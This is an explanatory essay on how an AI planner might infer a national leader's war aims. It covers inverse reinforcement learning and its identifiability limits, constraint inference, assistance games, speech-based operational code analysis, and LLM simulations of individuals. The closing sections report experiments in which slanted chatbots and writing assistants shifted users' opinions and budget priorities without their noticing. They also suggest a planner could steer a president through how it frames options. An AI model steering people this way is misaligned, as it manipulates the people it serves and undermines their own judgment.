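Most of this work uses a model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations, called states, and a set of actions available in each. A transition rule gives the chance of reaching each state after each action. A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a discount factor *β*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The decision-maker tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible, where *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ at the next, and so on:

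*r*₀ + *β* *r*₁ + *β*² *r*₂ + …

Reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour for a given reward function. This suits chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but scrambling an egg well has no obvious score. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists separately developed much the same mathematics.

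Inferring people's goals, rather than only copying their behaviour, helps a machine predict what they will do in new circumstances. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily that economists had little record of how people behave when the tax is low. The economists inferred what drivers wanted from their choices under the high tax, then simulated lower taxes. An AI planner would also need to infer goals, because it has to judge plans that the president has never faced.

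Real people don't always take the best action, so most methods assume that they take better actions more often. In the commonest version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the action's value including everything that follows from it. An observer who knows how often someone takes actions *a* and *b* in state *s* can then calculate how much more *a* is worth:

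*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*) = ln [probability of *a* ÷ probability of *b*]

If a general attacks in 80% of similar battles and waits in 20%, attacking is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more to him than waiting. Economists usually attribute the variation to reasons the observer can't see, while machine-learning researchers usually attribute it to a taste for varied behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that under standard assumptions the two explanations predict exactly the same choices, so no record of choices can show which is correct.

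The method works well when there is plenty of data. Rawat and Rust report that a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes in a test sample. Google Maps learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, which improved its recommended routes by 16 to 24% on its measure of quality.

### Many goals with the same best behaviour

Some of the ambiguity in the method is harmless. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each does not change the ranking of outcomes. Amin and Singh (2016) also note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function giving everything the same value makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any record of choices.

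A change called potential shaping causes more trouble. Attach any number *h*(*s*) to each state, and replace the reward function with

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* Σ *h*(*s*′) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Each action now earns a bonus for the state it leads to and pays back the bonus for the state it leaves. Over a whole course of action the bonuses cancel, except for the one attached to the starting state. Since that is the same for every course, the best behaviour does not change.

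Suppose an army stands at the border. Reaching the enemy's capital is worth 10 to the president, and each stage of the advance is worth −1. Let *h* be 4 at a river on the way and 0 everywhere else, and ignore discounting.

| Order | President's goal | Shaped goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the border | 0 | 0 |
| March to the river | −1 | 3 |
| Halt at the river | 0 | −4 |
| Cross the river and take the capital | 9 | 5 |

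Under both goals, taking the capital is worth 8 in total, stopping at the river is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0. So someone who watches the president send the army to the capital cannot tell which goal she has.

Now suppose the enemy destroys the road, so an order to march leaves the army where it was. The president would keep her troops at home, because the order loses 1 point and achieves nothing. An AI planner that had learned the shaped goal would still give the order 3 points and recommend it. Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping can cause this kind of failure whenever the transition rule changes. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The robot learned to crawl with a reward that their method had separated from its old way of moving, but it failed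 completely with a reward that still depended on that way of moving.

Watching the president for longer in the same conditions would not help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in one fixed setting identifies rewards only up to shaping, except in situations that never arise. War constantly changes the setting, so a planner that had learned only a shaped version of an aim could go wrong as soon as a road or an ally was lost.

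### When the observer does not know how the leader decides

All this assumes that the decision-maker pursues her goal fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function *R* paired with a decision procedure *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, *π* = *p*(*R*), but knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

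For any behaviour *π* and any reward function *R*, some decision procedure *p* gives *p*(*R*) = *π*. One such procedure ignores whatever goal it receives and always produces *π*, which proves the claim.

Three pairs of this kind fit any behaviour. Take a president who escalates whenever her army is losing.

- **Indifferent:** She values every outcome equally, and her decision procedure makes her escalate whatever her goal is.
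- **Greedy:** Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy:** Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An AI planner that accepted the first pair would have no reason to recommend anything. If it accepted the second, it would advise the president to do what she was already going to do, and if it accepted the third, it would advise her against everything she was about to do.

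Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running *p* on *R* yields *π*, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three pairs above adds only a line or two of code to the behaviour, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account, in which the president wants her province back but overrates her army, is probably longer because it has to specify how much she overrates it and in which situations.

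Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it. They use Ariely and colleagues' experiment, in which the digits of a social security number changed what students would pay. A full account of one student would have to state how strongly the digits affected him and why the effect was larger for some products than for others. People disagree about what counts as rational, and individuals change their minds when someone argues with them. How simple a program is also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

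A related result does not need the unproved step. For any sensible pair (*p*, *R*), we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a decision procedure that reverses the signs back before acting. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer, but the goal is the exact opposite. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a president who wants to win from one who wants to lose but acts exactly as if trying to win.

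Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the greatest possible loss. Observing behaviour cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour. If one of two plans is worth 1 and the other −1, and the AI cannot tell which is which, tossing a coin loses 1 on average compared with the better plan, half the loss from choosing the worse plan.

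Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less artificial example. Alice is playing poker with Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think his hand is weak, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think his hand is strong. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Her play in other hands would normally show which goal she had, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we can interpret that play only because we already assume a great deal about people.

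### A limit the observer cannot see

An observer who doesn't know that an ally could cut off the president's fuel may mistake her caution for a lack of interest. The table gives invented values for two leaders with the same four options.

| | Withdraw | Hold | Escalate | Invade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9, but her ally forbids it |
| Leader B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Both escalate, A because she cannot invade and B because he does not want to. Then the ally withdraws its objection. An AI planner that attributed B's goals to A would recommend that she escalate, which gives her 5 instead of 9. A planner that attributed A's goals to B would recommend that he invade, which gives him 2 instead of 5.

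B's values are also A's values with a penalty of 7 on invasion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Let *r* be the person's real reward, let Ψ measure how much each action counts against the limits, and let *ξ* be the penalty that the limits impose for this. An observer who ignores the limits can explain the behaviour perfectly with the reward *r* − Ψ*ξ*, but that reward may not predict the person's behaviour once the limits are gone. In the example, any penalty of 4 or more on invasion makes A escalate, so an observer cannot tell the exact size of the penalty from her behaviour.

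The same difficulty arises in traffic research. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward function can mistake the effects of closed routes and data errors for the traveller's preferences. A model could then match every observed journey and still misjudge what drivers would do if a closed road reopened.

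One response, proposed by Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, is to consider every goal that fits the evidence and choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If A's goals and B's goals are the only candidates, escalating could lose 4 and invading could lose 3, so this cautious rule recommends invading. If invasion might be worth as little as −10 to B, invading could lose 15 and the rule recommends escalating. The recommendation therefore depends on how much a leader who has never invaded might hate doing so, which his choices do not show.

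### What makes a goal identifiable

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows that observing someone's choices under two sufficiently different transition rules is usually enough to determine their reward function up to a constant. In the example of the army at the border, the ruined road changes the transition rules. If the president now keeps her troops at home, her choice shows that she never valued the order to march for its own sake.

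The two sets of observations may come from different people, provided that they share one reward function and one pattern of error. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact conditions under which the reward function can then be recovered. In some cases, two people who face the same situation but differ in patience are enough. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design the conditions freely needs only a few of them. Nobody can put a leader through several wars as an experiment, but elections and changes of alliance sometimes alter one condition while leaving others in place.

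Another way is to assume that the observer already knows the value of one action in every state. If halting is always worth 0, the shaped goal in the table is impossible, because it gives −4 for halting at the river. Rawat and Rust warn that a model built on a wrong value can fit every observed choice and still make wrong predictions. Assigning 0 to halting or leaving a war could be wrong, since McNaughton thought that most of what the United States had at stake in Vietnam depended on how it left.

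Beliefs raise a similar problem. Suppose a third leader also values conquest at 9 but thinks an invasion would fail. He too will escalate. Researchers can recover beliefs when they know the goal. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so Rawat and Rust used the direction of their serves to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed. Economists who want to recover the goal often assume that people's beliefs match the real frequencies of events. That assumption is reasonable for someone who drives to work every day but poor for leaders who start a war expecting the enemy's government to collapse within days.

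Watching a leader in more situations does not solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because the observer in their argument already knows what the person would do in every situation. Solving it requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

### Learning the limits along with the goal

Researchers were already inferring constraints from behaviour by 2019, and several groups have developed new methods since 2023. Most of these methods assume the goal is known. If an expert gets less reward than she could have, the method searches for a limit that would explain the shortfall. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) does this for several tasks at once, each with its own known reward, and looks for a single limit that accounts for the behaviour in all of them. Likewise, an observer who knew that A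 valued invasion at 9 could conclude from her restraint that something was stopping her. In a war, though, the planner is still trying to find out how much the leader values invasion.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the case in which the observer knows the limits and must find the goal. They prove that if the reward function could be anything, the learned goal will not carry over reliably to new conditions and limits. The observer can recover the goal exactly only by restricting the possible reward functions beforehand, so that neither shaping nor a penalty for approaching the limits could be mistaken for part of the goal.

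Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn preferences and limits together. They assume that several people have different preferences but face the same limits. They tested their method on small grids of grass, rock, water and ordinary ground, where nobody could enter water. One simulated traveller preferred grass and another preferred rock. The method received ten routes from each, shuffled and unlabelled. It sorted the routes into two groups, estimated the preferences behind each group, and then looked for unvisited squares that, if forbidden, would make the observed routes more likely.

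The method identified the water squares and the two travellers' main preferences. On a five-by-five grid, its error in locating the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But it marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither traveller had visited them, and it did this more often when it had fewer routes to learn from. The researchers also had to specify how many kinds of traveller there were. The method handles only absolute limits, whereas an election or an uneasy ally usually makes an option less attractive without making it impossible.

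Separating the two kinds of traveller did little to help the method find the limits. When Shah and colleagues made it treat all the routes as coming from one kind of traveller, its average error over 50 runs was 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two kinds, and in both cases the error varied between runs by more than that difference. The test also left out the hardest case, which is the one Leader A is in. Both simulated travellers disliked the water they couldn't enter, so the method never had to recognise a forbidden square that someone wanted to reach.

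The four-option example suggests when such a method would succeed. Suppose the leaders choose by the rule described earlier, in which better actions are more likely, with the values in the table as the exponents. Assuming that invasion is forbidden makes A's decision to escalate about 49 times as likely, and B's only 4% more likely. The method would therefore easily detect A's constraint if it were given how much she wanted to invade. On a grid, it can infer how much a traveller likes rock from his choices about the rock squares that are open to him. To infer how much A wanted to invade, a planner would need a similarly close substitute for invasion that she had been free to choose.

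Researchers are still studying how to learn limits without any examples of people breaking them, as in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026).

### How few decisions a war provides

Many of these proofs assume that the observer knows how often a person takes each action in each situation. Google had data on 110 million trips, while the table of major American decisions in Vietnam contains about four for Johnson and four for Nixon. A closer reading would find more decisions, but they would not be separate observations of the same choice, since the troops Johnson landed in March 1965 changed his options in July. If a leader faces a situation once and escalates, an observer learns that escalating was probably the better option for him, but not how much better.

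In the four-option example, under the same rule, B would invade about 4% of the time and A never would. An observer would need to watch roughly 70 comparable decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing B invade at least once. With four decisions, the chance would be about 16%.

Combining several leaders would provide more data, but the theorems on multiple decision-makers require them to share a goal. Ellsberg's rules for Vietnam treat successive presidents as one decision-maker, which makes the pattern visible but leaves out any differences in what each president wanted. A method that learned from so few cases might also make the mistake that Shah and colleagues found, treating whatever nobody had tried as forbidden. For example, no president used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but that alone does not show whether presidents thought the weapons useless or abhorrent, or feared the Soviet response.

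### Games in which the person helps the machine

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person acts while a machine watches. In assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same setting and both try to achieve the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these as it watches the human. Since the human knows that the robot is learning, she may do something just to show it what she wants.

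Suppose that an ally's veto has just ended and an AI planner assigns equal probability to A's goals and B's goals. Recommending an invasion is worth 9 if the leader has A's goals and 2 if the leader has B's, or 5.5 on average, and recommending escalation is worth 5. If the planner first finds out which goals the leader has, it can recommend invasion to A and escalation to B, which is worth 7 on average. The planner should therefore ask, as long as asking reduces that value by less than 1.5. It would lack this reason to consult the leader before a drastic step if it were sure of its first guess.

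An AI planner can usefully consult a leader only if she knows the answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the standard model, in which the human knows the objective and the robot does not. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some of her values cannot be weighed against each other, the function the robot is trying to estimate does not exist. The objection applies to leaders who form their aims as options appear. Such a leader could still tell the planner that she prefers to escalate, and the planner would wrongly record this as something she had known all along.

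Some newer models relax the assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets the human's goal change over time, as a war aim might after China enters the war, but the human always knows the current goal. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person faces a multi-armed bandit, which is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. She does not know which machine she will like best and learns by playing. A robot sees which machines she picks but not what she gets from them, and tries to help her do well overall.

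Chan and colleagues find conditions under which the robot can help a person who does not yet know what she wants. They also find that people who choose well on their own are not always the easiest to help. For example, if a person plays the same slot machine again after a good result and switches after a bad one, each choice shows the robot how the last play turned out. Someone with a cleverer strategy may win more alone but reveal less to the robot.

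The bandit models preferences that people discover. Each machine's payout to a person is fixed before she plays, and she learns it by playing. A leader who learned by trial that occupying a city was not worth the trouble would fit the model well, though she would have few chances to try again. The model does not fit a leader whose valuation of the city depends on how her staff described it that morning. An AI planner's own suggestions might also change what a leader wants, which is a separate problem for methods that learn from her answers.

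### What people assume about one another

People routinely infer one another's wishes without proof that they are entitled to. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to build the assumptions people use into a program. It allows for choices that mislead, for example because someone has false beliefs or gives in to temptation when a reward is close and so seems larger. The program divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures the person's impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

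In one test an imaginary diner ate at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three. On the third he took a longer route to a vegetarian café, which kept him away from the doughnuts. Counting his choices would suggest that he liked the doughnuts better. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, because the detour made sense if he was avoiding temptation. Of the 50 people they asked, 54% also thought he preferred the café. In another test, people wrote their own explanations of a single trip, and the program's three most likely explanations were the same as theirs.

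These are small results. With 50 people, 54% is hard to tell from an even split. Evans and colleagues also could not know what an imaginary diner really wanted, so they measured success by agreement with human judges, a standard they hoped later work would replace. Still, the program made reasonable inferences from a handful of choices by allowing for a short list of ordinary human failings. A leader who keeps putting off a painful peace negotiation might resemble the diner, and a program that allowed for this would not automatically conclude that she wanted the war to go on.

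Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of reply. They write that their result is no reason for despair, and that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of a red-faced man shouting insults. Nearly everyone assumes that he is angry and that anger is unpleasant for him. Programmers may build such assumptions into a system without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be prohibitively complex to write and cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

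The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first seems. The theorem shows that goals cannot be learned from behaviour without any assumptions, and the reply is that a few modest assumptions remove most of the ambiguity. They certainly rule out the strangest possibilities, such as that Johnson wanted to be humiliated in Vietnam and pursued that goal badly, which no historian of the war argues.

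They do much less for leaders A and B, who are both sensible people with ordinary goals. Historians who disagree about Johnson's decisions also share most of their assumptions about human nature, and differ over how free he was and what he believed. A planner would learn more about A from an aide who knew of the ally's veto than from a better theory of human error. Even then, it would know only that A's choice revealed nothing about how much she valued an invasion, so someone would still have to ask her.

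## Tests of methods that learn aims from words or answers

Analysts cannot interview an enemy president, and a friendly one may have little time for questions, so political scientists have long tried to work out what leaders think from what they say in public.

### Scoring the verbs in speeches

The best-developed method is operational code analysis. Nathan Leites of the RAND Corporation used the term in the early 1950s for the rules of political conduct he found in the writings of Soviet leaders. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George turned the idea into ten questions about a leader's beliefs. Five concern how the leader sees politics, for example as basically friendly or hostile, and five concern how he thinks people should act in it, for example which means work best.

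Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young later found a way to answer these questions by counting verbs. A coder, now usually a computer program, picks out each verb in a speech that describes one political actor doing something to another, and notes whether the actor is the speaker's side or someone else. Each verb scores −3 for punishing, −2 for threatening, −1 for opposing, 1 for supporting, 2 for promising and 3 for rewarding.

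Suppose a president's speech contains 20 such verbs. Eight describe her own side: two promises, three expressions of support, one of opposition and two threats. Twelve describe other countries, with nine hostile verbs and three friendly ones. The table shows four of the main indices.

| Index | How to calculate it | This speech |
|---|---|---|
| How friendly the political world is | Friendly share of others' acts minus hostile share | −0.5 |
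| How cooperative her own strategy is | Cooperative share of her side's acts minus hostile share | 0.25 |
| How intense her tactics are | Average score of her side's acts, divided by 3 | 0.08 |
| How far she controls events | Her side's acts as a share of all acts | 0.4 |

Studies using the method have found that presidents' beliefs can change sharply after a shock. Walker, Schafer and Young (1998) found that Jimmy Carter's beliefs were fairly steady until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, after which he described a more hostile world. Renshon (2008), in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems*, found a marked change in George W. Bush's beliefs after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, coded speeches by George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton with the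 same method and compared the results with how each president handled conflicts abroad.

These changes do not show whether the presidents' aims were stable, because someone with fixed aims should still see the world as more hostile after an invasion or a terrorist attack. The indices measure beliefs about politics and preferences for certain means, but not the aims those means serve. "We will fight to recover the province" and "we will fight to keep the border where it is" contain the same verb and get the same score, although the aims are opposites. Presidents also seldom write their own speeches. An AI planner could use an operational code to guess whether a leader will threaten or negotiate, but it would have to learn the leader's aim from another source.

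### Why leaders misstate their terms

Speeches would be a poor source of leaders' aims even if a program could interpret them perfectly. James Fearon argued that states sometimes fight because each knows something the other doesn't, such as how much loss it would accept, and gains by misstating it.

To see why, suppose the enemy thinks the president is equally likely to be determined or hesitant. Either way, she has a 0.7 chance of taking the whole province in a war. The determined president counts the losses from war as 0.1 of the province's value, so she will settle for 0.6 of it. The hesitant one counts them as 0.4 and will settle for 0.3. If the enemy believed what she said, the hesitant president would also say her minimum was 0.6 and get twice what she would settle for.

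The enemy knows this, so it ignores her words and works out its own best offer. An offer of 0.6 satisfies both kinds of president and leaves the enemy with 0.4. An offer of 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if she is hesitant. If she is determined, that offer leads to a war worth 0.2 to the enemy, assuming its own costs are 0.1. The lower offer gives the enemy 0.45 on average, which is more than 0.4, so it offers 0.3 and accepts a 50% chance of a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

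An AI planner that learned from the president's speeches would find a demand for 0.6 whichever kind of president she was. Thousands more speeches would not help, because both kinds would give the same ones. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the bias either, because the determined president is telling the truth. Leaders also have reasons to understate their aims, as when Putin denied any plan to occupy Ukraine on the day he invaded it.

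Leaders' words are more informative when taking them back would hurt the leader. A president who promises in a televised speech to secure the province may lose office if she gives it up, so a hesitant president would be less willing to make that promise. But the promise then constrains her, as the annexations constrained Putin.

An AI planner on the president's own side has an advantage, because she has no reason to bluff it. She could tell it that she would accept 0.3. But the system would then contain the number that the enemy most wants to know, so she might reasonably refuse to enter it.

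### Language models that stand in for a person

A language model can read everything a leader has said and then answer questions as if it were that leader. The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a tool that lets CIA analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Analysts already compiled profiles of leaders from public information and intelligence that spies collected, and the chatbot now helps with that work. The article contains no figures on how often the virtual leaders are right. If Fearon is right, a virtual president built from public statements should repeat the real president's bluffs, so the secret intelligence is more valuable than the public statements.

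Tests on ordinary people do provide figures. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played five games for real money, in one of which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. A language model then tried to predict each person's answers to 150 survey questions and choices in the games. Two weeks later the participants did both again. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, with these results:

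| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The group's commonest answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model given age, sex, race, party and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

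The interviews clearly helped the model predict opinions. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, so the model often had to infer an answer, for example that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. But the interviews did not help it predict how people behaved in games involving money. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on those values when something is at stake. The games are the more relevant test because war aims involve trade-offs, and there the model did no better than someone guessing the average.

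The last row is also evidence about stability. People changed about one survey answer in five within two weeks, although little had happened to them in between. Some of those changes were careless mistakes, but a simulation of a person can't be expected to predict answers that the person would not repeat.

Earlier results were less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", which are language models given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions and told to answer as that person. The twins and the humans then answered the same questions in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, on a measure that gives 0.833 to an answer one point off on a seven-point scale. Models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

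The twins did somewhat better at ranking people, for example by how much they felt in control of their lives. The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for models given only demographic facts. The correlation was lower on political questions and on questions where people might want to give a respectable answer, and both conditions apply when a leader talks about a war.

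Park and colleagues had a newer model, long interviews and standard survey questions, any of which might explain their better results. They confirmed that a model given only demographic facts resembles a generic model more than it resembles the person. With interviews and surveys the pattern reversed, and the simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time. Other recent work is more sceptical. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of people fail to make models faithful to individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality, including for people with unusually high or low scores, and concluded that a low average error does not prove that a model has captured an individual. A model can achieve a low average error by giving everybody typical answers, which may not match those of a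 head of government.

Leaders also provide the wrong kind of data for these methods. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that published twins rely on purpose-built interviews and questionnaires, and that nobody had tested twins made from the mixed records organisations already hold. A foreign leader would leave only mixed records.

The closest test on politicians is *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), which had models predict individual members' votes from descriptions of them. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a simulation of that parliament scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect. National party was the main guide to a member's vote, so much of this success comes from knowing party lines. A president sets the party line on a war rather than following it. The simulated members also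 leaned to the centre-left.

Wargames come closer to testing wartime decisions. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models chose actions for five governments from a list, which tests their choice of means for a country, not their knowledge of any one leader. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. Newer models may follow such descriptions better. If they don't, a virtual president would mostly reflect the model's assumptions about what a government should do.

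Peng and colleagues found that their twins reproduced the results of well-known experiments better than those of new ones, probably because the underlying model was trained on text about the well-known ones. People often choose differently between two options when a third appears, but the twins did not. A virtual president might therefore rank peace settlements more consistently than the real president, and an analyst who questioned the virtual one could wrongly conclude that the real president's aims were settled.

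### Questions for people who are still deciding

Even if the president is willing to answer questions, she may not yet know the answers. Two writers described this problem long before anyone thought of using a machine to solve it.

In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), Charles Hitch, a RAND economist who later became McNamara's comptroller at the Pentagon, reported from experience that official statements of national objectives were usually missing or too vague to use. He wrote that RAND had never begun a major study with satisfactory objectives. Its analysts started with tentative ones and revised them as they learned what each weapon could do and would cost. Hitch thought the revised objectives were sometimes a study's most important result.

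Hitch's argument is compatible with leaders having fixed preferences. A president who has always known exactly how much she wants the province still can't sensibly make taking it her objective until she knows what she would have to give up for it. Analysis would then change her objective in the same way that bad news from the front changes her minimum terms.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, went further in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract and instead choose values and policies at the same time. An official comparing two similar policies needs to know only whether a little more of one good thing is worth a little less of another, and may have no opinion about the total value of either. He also noted that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. Similarly, in 1965, officials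 advising Johnson supported sending troops although McNaughton thought they wanted three different endings to the war.

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that this method suits only situations in which present policy is roughly satisfactory. Someone who compares only options close to current policy will never examine a very different one. Johnson's government escalated the Vietnam War in this way in 1965, after dismissing withdrawal. An AI planner that asked a president only about small changes to the current plan could learn her preferences among those changes accurately and never ask about the best option.

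John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade turn these observations into advice for questioners in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999). They have in mind surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect the environment, a question most people have never considered. They compare the questioner to an architect who helps someone build a value, rather than an archaeologist who digs up an existing one. Because there is no true value to check an answer against, they judge the answer by the process that led to it, and they propose a "building code" for that process. Broadly, the questioner should make sure that people understand the problem and the alternatives, direct their attention to the information that matters rather than whatever stands out, help them face the trade-offs, and check whether their answers hold when the question changes.

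The president has been offered half her province. A questioner following the code would describe this offer to her both as a gain and as a loss, and show her at least two settlements side by side. He would ask her to choose between them and to say how many months of fighting each is worth, then ask again a week later. If her answers conflicted, he would show her the conflict and let her resolve it.

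Asking a leader the same question in different ways would often produce a range instead of a single number, and a range may be enough. Suppose that one plan recovers half the province with 5,000 deaths and another recovers all of it with 30,000. The second plan is better only if recovering the other half is worth more than 25,000 additional deaths to her. If her answers range from 10,000 to 20,000, the first plan is better. If they range from 15,000 to 40,000, they don't settle which plan is better, and a planner that picks one is making the judgment for her.

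This procedure is harder to apply to one president than to a survey. A survey can test for the influence of an arbitrary starting number by randomly giving people different numbers. The president hears one number first, and if she behaves like the students Ariely and colleagues tested, she will keep her later answers consistent with her first. Getting the same answer a week later would then be weak evidence that her aim is stable.

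### Menus, drafts and advice

The options people are offered affect which one they choose. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a camera at about $170 or a better one at about $240, and half chose each. When the list also included a camera at about $470, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those who chose one of the original two, the share preferring the better camera rose from half to nearly three-quarters. The third camera gave people no reason to change their minds about the other two, except that it made the second look like a compromise.

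Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials like to give a president one real choice and place it in the middle of a list such as nuclear war, present policy and surrender. An AI planner could steer a president towards the middle without intending to. If it drafts three plans and the third is extreme, the president may move towards the second only because it is in the middle, as the camera buyers did. The planner could then record this as a preference for moderate escalation.

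Writing aids can change opinions too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to suggest sentences favouring one side. They wrote more in favour of that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved towards it. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2024) found the same effect with more than 2,500 people and several political issues. Many participants did not notice the slant, and warning them about it did not remove the effect.

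These participants had little at stake and probably few firm opinions on some of the topics, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect on a president defending a policy she has held for years. They are a better guide to the case that matters most here, a leader who must explain a new war before working out what it is for. If her staff draft the announcement with an AI system, its suggested phrases may supply the reason for the war, which she will then have to repeat in public.

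Talking with a slanted chatbot also affects how people set priorities. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked about 300 American Democrats and Republicans to imagine being a mayor with money to divide among four public services. Participants proposed a division, discussed it with a chatbot, and then made a final decision. The experimenters had given some chatbots a liberal slant and others a conservative one. Participants moved their budgets toward the chatbot's slant, including those from the opposing party. This is the closest of these experiments to a choice of war aims, because a budget shows how much someone values each purpose.

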